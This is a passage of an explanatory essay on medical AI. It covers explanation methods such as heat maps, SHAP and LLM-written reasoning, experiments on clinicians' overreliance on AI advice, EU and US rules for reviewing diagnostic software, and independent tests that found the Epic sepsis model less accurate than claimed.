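
The computer then smooths the grid and lays it in colour over the image. The network that Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested in *Fool Me Once?* had a grid of 7 by 7 squares and 1,024 patterns. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each square would be 5 centimetres across.

The map shows which areas of the image the network used as evidence, but not what it detected there. A red patch could mean that the network responded to a nodule or to the rib in front of it. Because the formula replaces negative totals with zero, the map also leaves out evidence against the diagnosis. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, heat maps sometimes highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts that happened to accompany the disease in the training data. Such a map can expose a bad reason for a diagnosis, but this helps only if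 the clinician recognises that the reason is bad.

When software makes a prediction from a list of facts about a patient, an importance score shows how much each fact contributed. SHAP, a common method, starts with the average prediction and adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order. Suppose the average predicted risk of cancer is 10%. For one woman, the program predicts 16% from the size of her nodule alone, 14% from her smoking history alone, and 30% from both. Size adds 6 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 11. Smoking adds 4 or 14 points, so its score is 9. The two scores add up to 20 points, the difference between her predicted risk and the average.

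The scores don't show that 10 of those 20 points come from the combination of size and smoking, because the method splits those 10 points equally between the two. They also don't show whether a fact causes the disease or just tends to accompany it. With 20 facts there are about a million combinations to try, so programs usually estimate the scores from a sample of them.

Another method, LIME, makes many altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula that imitates the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that any such imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) discusses this objection and mentions a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained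 networks. An explanation can therefore seem right to a doctor because it fits what she knows about the disease, even if it doesn't fit what the network did.

### An experiment with deliberately biased AI

In a study published in *JAMA* in 2023 and described in The Hospitalist, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice an AI's bad reasoning. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states reviewed the cases of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. They used each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways.

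The clinicians assessed the first two patients without AI, and 73% of their judgements were correct. Of the next six patients, three came with predictions from a standard AI model and three with AI predictions that the researchers had deliberately biased, as Miliard explains in *JAMA research*. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. For the ninth patient, the clinicians saw advice from a hypothetical colleague.

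About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw a heat map with each prediction. When the model was biased, the map highlighted something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The table shows how accuracy changed from the 73% baseline, in percentage points.

| AI model | Predictions only (231 clinicians) | Predictions and heat maps (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
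| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from biased predictions. Without the maps, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have, and adding the maps did little to correct this. Jabbour had expected participants to notice that the model relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, because the researchers had made the explanations as obvious as they could.

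One possible reason is that the clinician has to draw several conclusions from the map. She must see that it highlights bone, realise that the model's prediction is based on the patient's age, and decide to disregard it. Even then, she knows only that the prediction had a poor basis, and an 85-year-old patient may still have pneumonia.

The study was an online survey, so it doesn't show how clinicians would behave with real patients. The participants were younger than average, and their job was to decide on treatment. Radiologists, who interpret X-rays for a living, might have understood the heat maps better.

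### Later experiments with images

More recent evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond the Michigan study. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Clinicians tended to like heat maps, but the more rigorous studies rarely found that the maps improved their decisions.

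In one of these studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. When the explanations led them to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency physicians saw heat maps while checking real patients' X-rays for COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In an experiment with 92 radiologists, heat maps did not reduce reliance on incorrect suggestions, even when shown with numerical scores.

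Clinicians may not examine an explanation more closely when they most need to. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Ud Din and colleagues report that physicians paid no more attention to an AI system's explanations when its advice was unsafe than when it was safe. The physicians were treating six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, using a mannequin.

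Explanations helped radiologists in an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues, cited by Hatherley and colleagues. The radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays and were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the AI's output alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. But in a study by Tang and colleagues, mentioned by Kayser and colleagues, maps showing the location of lung nodules did not improve performance. Heat maps seem to help under some conditions, but it isn't yet clear which.

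Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives. Only six of the 51 studies directly tested how explanations affected reliance on wrong advice, and two of these found a clear improvement. One, with only 16 participants, showed clinicians similar past cases, and the other, with only 10, presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The results of a larger study, with 118 people, favoured counterfactual explanations, the kind that the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, but its participants were not medical experts.

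### Explanations in words

A language model can explain its advice in sentences, as a colleague would. This makes the explanation easier to follow but may also make wrong advice more persuasive. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which physicians agreed more often with diagnoses when a language model explained them, although the explanations contained errors.

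Kayser and colleagues compared written explanations with heat maps. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students with training in chest X-rays, but most were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. The X-rays were split equally between no explanation, a heat map, a written explanation and both. Written explanations alone made participants rely on the AI too much. Adding a heat map reduced this overreliance, and the combination was the most useful format.

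Three experienced radiologists also rated how much accurate information each explanation contained. Highly rated explanations helped participants when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lung, and participants were more likely to agree when they saw its highly rated explanation. The AI chose a diagnosis and then generated an explanation for it, using patterns learned from real radiology reports. Such an explanation can correctly describe a shadow's position and size and still support the wrong disease.

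*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases. A control group worked without AI, while the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

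Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify its errors, but their data support this only weakly. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so some of the gain may have come from better advice. Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4 was correct. But there was no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally accurate in every format, although this comparison excludes many of the cases where its help could have mattered most.

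When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice about 30% of the time, whether or not they saw the reasoning. Those who saw the list of five followed its wrong first choice 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can make doctors feel they have considered everything.

When AI advice links to medical literature, doctors can check the sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then with CORA's answers and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

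The physicians also judged whether the sources supported CORA's answers. When physicians were initially right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the sources may not have caused the difference, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

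Physicians still have good reason to check the sources. CORA was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians rating an answer found support for it, and 66% of the time when they did not.

### Whether testing matters more than explanation

These results strengthen the case for spending less effort on explaining individual outputs and more on testing whether the software works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that opaque software is not radically different from much of medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Because medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, London thinks carefully testing whether an intervention helps is more important than explaining how it works. Patients suffer if putting explanation first delays useful treatments.

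Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a similar position in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They doubted that current explanation methods could justify decisions about individual patients, partly because a doctor has to guess what in a highlighted region influenced the AI's output. They recommended thorough validation instead, and thought explanations were more useful to developers and auditors studying a system's behaviour across many cases.

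Rudin would rather developers build models that people can understand from the start. An example is a points table in which nodule size, age and smoking history each add to a patient's risk. The radiologist could check every step without needing a second model to explain the first. In Rudin's view, an interpretable model can in principle replace any opaque one. London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train. They may also be less accurate on complex tasks, and a points table that missed more cancers than a neural network would harm patients even if it were easier to understand.

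A program that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why accuracy alone may not be enough. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. Doctors thought this must be wrong because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. London points out that the prediction was correct. Patients with asthma survived more often because they received more aggressive treatment. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide whom to send home, it might have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive. Checking the program against old records would not have revealed the danger, because its predictions matched the records.

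Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that importance scores would not have resolved the doctors' confusion either. The scores would have shown asthma as the main reason for the low risk, but not the extra treatment. This is true, but they undervalue the scores, because a doctor who sees asthma listed as a protective factor has reason to ask why. The case also supports Rudin, since the developers of an interpretable model could notice such a rule before any hospital used the model.

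### Explaining who built and tested the software

Theunissen and Browning propose an "institutional explanation", an account of why a clinician should rely on a system in her own practice. It covers what the developers wanted the system to do, how they worked with clinicians, how they tested it and when it will be retested. For instance, a doctor who learned that software for recognising melanoma was trained mainly on pictures of light-skinned people would have reason to be cautious about its output for a dark-skinned patient, even without a heat map.

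Accuracy figures are part of such an explanation, but they need context. Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease was about 90% accurate on well-lit, centred photographs. In clinics, many photographs were dim, blurred or off-centre, and the program did worse or could not read them. Theunissen and Browning therefore want engineers and clinicians to test systems together where they will be used, and to keep auditing them because patients and diseases change.

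However, an institutional explanation mostly concerns groups of patients. If the software usually rated nodules like the woman's correctly, the explanation would not have warned the radiologist about this error. Developers also have an interest in describing their work favourably, so someone independent needs to check what they report.

Hatherley and colleagues propose combining institutional explanations with explanations of individual outputs. They note that human experts also give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that doctors rely on these reasons anyway. The comparison is only partly fair, because a doctor can question a colleague further and the colleague is answerable for the reply. To limit over-reliance, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making clinicians wait thirty seconds or record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice.

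### What clinicians and patients need

A radiologist needs a reason to accept or reject the software's rating. She can use details that she can check against the scan, such as the nodule location and size that the software reports. A warning that the scan is unlike those in the developer's tests would also help. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends that clinicians know a system's intended use, limitations and degree of uncertainty, and the evidence for its output, so that they can decide whether to trust, verify or reject that output. *From Algorithm to Bedside* suggests asking whether developers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong.

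Patients have different decisions to make. Theunissen and Browning describe a woman whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. A program predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to have the treatment. They could not tell her how the program had been trained, which cancers it was most reliable for or when it was last evaluated. She was weighing the prediction against how miserable the treatment made her, and a list of the facts behind the prediction would have been little help. She needed to know how much of the recommendation rested on the program, how reliable it was for her type of cancer, and what was likely to happen if she refused.

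Explanations of individual outputs can still help people without medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) describes an online experiment with 4,302 participants, in which explanations helped people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. But understanding a report is only part of deciding what to do about it.

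Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm start from the idea that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis. In a 2020 article, they proposed that patients have access to four kinds of information for this purpose:

- how the system used their data;
- what biases it might have;
- how well it performs;
- how the system and the clinicians divided the work.

None of this requires reconstructing the network's reasoning. The proposal would also cover diagnostic software that probably falls outside Article 86 of the AI Act. For the proposal to work, a hospital would have to let someone reconsider the diagnosis, such as a second radiologist who reads the scan without seeing the rating.

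This information would have been most useful to the woman with the nodule soon after her scan. But the hospital could only have told her how often low ratings were wrong if someone had measured it.

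## Review before use: the EU AI Act and the US rules for decision support

The European Union and the United States both require a review of most diagnostic software before it can be sold, so developers usually have to measure how well it performs first. Both also rely on the clinician who will use the software. EU law will require developers and hospitals to enable her to oversee it, while US law exempts some software from review because she can check its advice herself.

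### Certification as a medical device

In the EU, software intended to diagnose disease is a medical device, so its developer has to follow the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The developer of the lung software starts by stating its intended purpose, such as "to estimate the risk of cancer in nodules on chest CT scans of adults". The developer then has to show that the software is safe and performs well for that purpose, but not for any other.

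The purpose also determines the risk class. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm.

From class IIa upwards, the developer needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The developer chooses the notified body and pays its fees. The body's assessors examine the technical documents and clinical evidence, and audit how the developer designs and tests its software. If they are satisfied, the developer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

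The evidence doesn't have to include a trial showing that patients did better. The developer may be able to test the software on stored scans, cite published studies, or show that its product is equivalent to one already on the market. The MASAI trial provided far more evidence than a developer normally needs for a certificate.

### What the AI Act adds

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the AI Act treats a medical device as high-risk if the AI is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs a third-party assessment. The lung software meets both conditions, as do the vast majority of AI medical devices. Some class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, may not count as high-risk.

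The Act adds requirements on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, among other things. The notified body checks these as part of the device assessment, so the developer doesn't need a second certificate.

Article 14 covers human oversight. It requires the provider, here the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the hospital to take. They must enable the person in charge to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

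- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

A notified body could use this article to object to the interface that Omeljančiuk and colleagues described, which asks a radiologist for her reasons only when she disagrees with the software. The developer can remove that prompt, but a radiologist cannot do so by herself, and a hospital might not be able to either.

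Article 14 is weaker on automation bias, because the trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness of the problem may not be enough to prevent it. A developer might add a warning to the screen and claim to have complied, even if radiologists caught no more cancers as a result. A more informative test would be to show radiologists some wrong ratings before certification, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms, and count how many they correct. A notified body could argue that "effective" oversight requires such a test, but the article doesn't mention one.

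Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep logs. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must make sure they suit the system's purpose. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

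These duties address part of what went wrong in the nodule case. The hospital would have to give the radiologist authority to override a rating and teach her what the software tends to miss. Article 26 doesn't mention time, although "support" could be read to include it. It is also unclear whether the authority to override a rating would cover the hospital's own rule that a low rating means no follow-up.

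Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for their obligations under the Act. The guide slightly overstates these obligations by listing an assessment of the system's impact on fundamental rights as mandatory. Article 27 requires that assessment only for systems listed in Annex III, so a hospital could skip it for the lung software.

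### The 2026 amendment

None of these duties applies to the lung software yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the application of Articles 14 and 26 to medical devices by a year without changing their wording. The stated reason is that technical standards and the national bodies needed for assessments were late.

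| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on avoiding duplication between the AI Act and product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping AI Act duties it will limit |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies that assess devices to apply for designation under the AI Act |
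| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Until August 2028, the AI Act's main requirement to train the radiologist is Article 4, on AI literacy, which the amendment weakened. Hospitals must now "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

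Medical device manufacturers had wanted a larger change. Their associations asked for a single set of rules under the MDR, and the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of requirements. Its position prevailed, as the industry association MedTech Europe acknowledges, and only machinery was moved to that part of the annex.

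As a compromise, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements for devices where the MDR already protects people at least as well, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Either the Parliament or the Council can block its decision. Developers have to satisfy both laws in full until the Commission acts.

The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the developer's duty to design for human oversight (Article 14) but not the hospital's duties (Article 26). Article 14 seems a poor candidate for removal because the MDR has no specific rule on automation bias or on overriding an output, although it does require manufacturers to reduce errors caused by confusing design or users' lack of training. The AI Act and the MDR overlap more clearly on record-keeping and risk management.

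Article 111 is less conspicuous but may matter more to patients. Under it, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before August 2028 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that if even one unit of a given type and model was on the market in time, the developer can go on selling more units without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

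The exemption also covers deployers, so a private hospital that buys such software in 2029 may have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent person to oversee it. Software meant for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the amendment doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

The provision also gives developers a reason not to change an old design. Suppose the lung software misses nodules next to blood vessels, and the developer could correct this by replacing the neural network. If the replacement counts as a significant change, the developer must make the whole product comply with the AI Act. The developer may therefore put off the replacement, although its duties under the MDR to monitor the software and correct safety problems would limit the delay.

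### The reform of device law

The European Commission proposed separate changes to the MDR in December 2025. The proposal, COM(2025) 1023, would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). According to Taylor Wessing, device law would become the main framework for medical AI, and the AI Act would apply only to a limited extent. The manufacturers may therefore still get much of what they failed to get from the amendment.

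The Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write specific rules for AI devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which negotiations with the Council could begin, so the text may still change considerably.

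The committee also wants rules for hospitals on documentation and human oversight of high-risk devices. These rules would matter if most of the AI Act stopped applying to medical devices, because the MDR mainly covers manufacturers. Without a replacement for Article 26, a hospital might have no specific EU duty to train the radiologist or give them authority.

The Commission's proposal would also change the review itself by moving some software to a lower risk class and ending the five-year expiry of certificates. Notified bodies would review products periodically based on their risk, with surveillance audits every two years, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. If a product no longer needs a notified body after moving to a lower class, it also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk category for devices, so the change could remove both the independent check and the duties on human oversight.

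The proposal would also broaden the evidence that developers can use. Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR* reports that a published study could count as clinical data even without peer review. Manufacturers claiming that their product is equivalent to a competitor's could rely on public information and would no longer need a contract giving them access to its technical documents. Two neural networks with the same purpose can make different mistakes because their developers trained them on different patients. Public information often won't reveal this, though relying on it may be reasonable for two similar scalpels.

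The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members include companies that sell such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, but the concern is reasonable. Reducing duplication doesn't require fewer checks, because the AI Act already lets one notified body examine compliance with both laws in a single assessment.

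### The American exemption

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act for medical software, so the main question for a developer is whether its product is a medical device. If it is, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device. Software qualifies if it meets four conditions:

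- it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes measurements;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it gives recommendations or other support to a health professional rather than to a patient;
- it is intended to let her review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

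The lung software fails the first condition because it analyses scans. A different program might recommend a follow-up interval from a published guideline after the radiologist enters the size of the nodule and the patient's age and smoking history. That program could qualify if it shows the guideline and how it applied it. The radiologist could then compare the recommendation with the guideline and notice if the program had, for instance, treated a former smoker as someone who had never smoked.

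Under the FDA's guidance on these conditions, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, software should give clinicians "patient-specific information" so that they can examine the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgement. If the software reported only that a neural network had found a high risk, clinicians would have little to examine.

The FDA loosened its interpretation in January 2026. Under its 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of several options. In the 2026 guidance, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This enforcement discretion does not change the statute, and the agency can withdraw it.

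Requiring several options may have offered little protection anyway, since the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment readily followed a list's wrong first choice. But the new policy depends on a judgement that only one recommendation is appropriate, and a clinician would need to question that judgement when the software is wrong.

### Clearance and planned changes

Software that is not exempt usually has to pass an FDA review before sale. For most diagnostic software this means clearance. The developer must show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market. It must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. New types of device with low or moderate risk can go through a route called De Novo. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires stronger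 evidence.

The developer of the lung software might compare the software's results on stored scans with confirmed diagnoses and with the performance of an earlier product. The FDA can ask for a study in which radiologists read scans with and without the software. Clearance requires evidence about how well the software works, but the developer doesn't usually have to show that it reduces deaths from lung cancer.

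An update could make that evidence obsolete, and a significant change normally requires a new submission. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan as part of its review. In the plan, the developer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission for each one.

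The lung software's plan might allow the developer to retrain the network every year on images from newer scanners. It could require each new version to find at least as many cancers as the old one in a fixed set of test scans, without exceeding a set number of false alarms. If a version failed, the developer could not release it under the plan. Extending the software from adults to children would normally be outside such a plan and need its own review.

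The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and the notified body considered them during the first assessment. Both laws let a reviewer examine the procedure for updating software instead of every update. This protects patients only if the tests in the plan would detect an update that makes the software worse.

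### When the clinician replaces the regulator

For exempt software, the radiologist's ability to check a recommendation replaces FDA review. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since doctors have long used textbooks and printed guidelines without FDA review, and a program that merely finds the right page of a guideline shouldn't need a clinical trial.

However, the legal test is whether developers intend to let clinicians check the recommendations, not whether clinicians do so. A developer can decide for itself that its product qualifies, without measuring how long clinicians spend on a recommendation or how often they notice a wrong one. The difference matters because, in the experiments on explanations, clinicians often followed wrong advice even when they could inspect its basis.

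W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, criticises this reliance on clinicians. His objection extends well beyond the exemption, according to The Regulatory Review. National regulators expect doctors to use their own judgement, and hospitals without the staff to test software rely on that judgement too. Both levels of oversight therefore depend on the same doctor, who is usually in a hurry and may know little about how AI fails.

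In the short term, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians narrow, clearly defined tasks in overseeing AI, along with training and continued monitoring. In the longer term, he wants the FDA to assess medical AI as an independent tool that has to work safely with minimal supervision. Experts would then audit random samples of its results. Price thinks such software could also bring medical expertise to places with few doctors.

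Testing software by itself would supply the software-only comparison that MASAI lacked. It would also stop developers from answering every question about errors by pointing to the doctor. But it would not show whether the software misleads the doctors who use it. Regulators need to know how software performs both alone and with the clinicians who will use it.

The EU has no comparable exemption. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment can be a medical device whether or not a doctor can check its reasoning, so a developer would probably need a notified body to review even the program that applies a follow-up guideline. If the program had learned its recommendations from data, the AI Act's high-risk duties would also apply from August 2028. In Europe, then, the clinician's oversight supplements the review. This is safer for patients if the review is good, but it costs small developers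 more and may delay useful tools.

### What a review can miss

Review before use has two advantages over later measures. It can stop a bad product before anyone is hurt, and it applies to the company that can change the design. The radiologist can overrule only one rating at a time, whereas a notified body or the FDA can insist that the developer raise the software's sensitivity, or display its miss rate next to each result, before thousands of patients have had their scans.

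How much this achieves depends on the evidence. Price points to an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers had trained it but failed at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, so further tests there would not have revealed the problem.

Developers have also disclosed little about the patients in their data. According to The Regulatory Review, fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their datasets. Newer products may be better documented, and developers can collect this information without publishing it. But a hospital that served mostly Black patients would often have been unable to find out whether anyone had tested a product on Black patients.

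The obvious remedy is for each hospital to test the software on its own old scans, a form of local validation that Dennstädt and colleagues recommend. Article 26 doesn't explicitly require this, and small hospitals would find it hard to do well. Suppose the developer claims the software finds 95% of lung cancers, and a hospital tests it on scans from 40 patients who turned out to have the disease. It misses four, twice as many as expected. Even if the claim were true, the software would miss four or more about one time in seven, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the software was worse than claimed or the result was due to chance. If several hospitals pooled their scans, they would get a clearer estimate of the software's overall accuracy, but they might overlook a fault that affected only one of them.

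The 2026 amendment could help a little. It allows, but does not require, developers of AI medical devices to test them in real-world conditions before sale under the AI Act's rules. The tests must also meet any requirements in device law. A developer could therefore find out how the lung software performs with several hospitals' scanners and staff while the design was still easy to change.

General-purpose models are harder to fit into either system, because both start from a product's intended purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot and does not present it as a diagnostic tool may not be selling a medical device. A doctor can still describe a patient's symptoms to the chatbot and ask for a diagnosis. No notified body or regulator will have assessed it for that use, even though it may influence her more than a certified product would.

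The AI Act covers part of this problem. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A hospital that set up a chatbot to triage emergency patients could therefore become responsible for the system's documentation, testing and certification, which few hospitals could manage alone. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

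But the original provider doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A company could say this in its terms of use, which would leave the hospital with the provider's duties but without the information needed to fulfil them. The position of an individual doctor who consults the chatbot between appointments is even less certain, because it is doubtful whether one person's questions change a system's intended purpose. Unless her hospital has its own policy on chatbots, she may be the only person who checks the answer.

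## The Epic sepsis model: faults found after deployment

A software alert for sepsis spread through hundreds of hospitals in the United States before anyone outside the company that made it had measured how well it worked. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early antibiotics save lives, but the first symptoms are vague and doctors often recognise the condition late.

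Epic Systems sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. Every 15 minutes, the model calculates a risk score for each patient from the data in their record and triggers an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters. The model was proprietary, and its opacity worried the researchers who later tested it.

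### The Michigan study

The first independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of their 38,455 hospitalisations. Some of the results below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

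| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it (0.5 is a coin toss, 1 is perfect) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert | 83% |
| Alert rate | Share of all hospitalisations with an alert | 18% |
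| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that were right | 12% |

Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

For every 1,000 admissions, about 70 patients had sepsis. The model caught 23 and missed 47. It raised 180 alerts in all, so 157 were false alarms. A nurse who answers that many false alarms may start to ignore the alerts, a problem called alert fatigue.

Even the 23 correct alerts were less useful than they seem, because clinicians had already recognised most of these cases. Only 183 of the sepsis patients the model identified had not received antibiotics in time, or about five per 1,000 admissions and one in every 38 alerts.

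### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, who led the study, gave two reasons for the tool's lower accuracy in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it can't be expected to find the cases they overlook. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

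A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults found that the model's accuracy depended on when its scores were taken. When the researchers included scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). A doctor who orders a blood culture usually suspects an infection already. The researchers think the model was picking up this suspicion from the record and returning it to the doctor as a warning.

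This fault differs from the ones in the mammography experiments, where readers followed the software too closely. Some of the sepsis model's agreement with clinicians came from their own orders, but it could look like independent confirmation.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions could particularly use a good warning, but the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse there.

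### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the original formula, which was a form of logistic regression. It also replaces the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs. Hospitals can train the new version on data from their own past patients.

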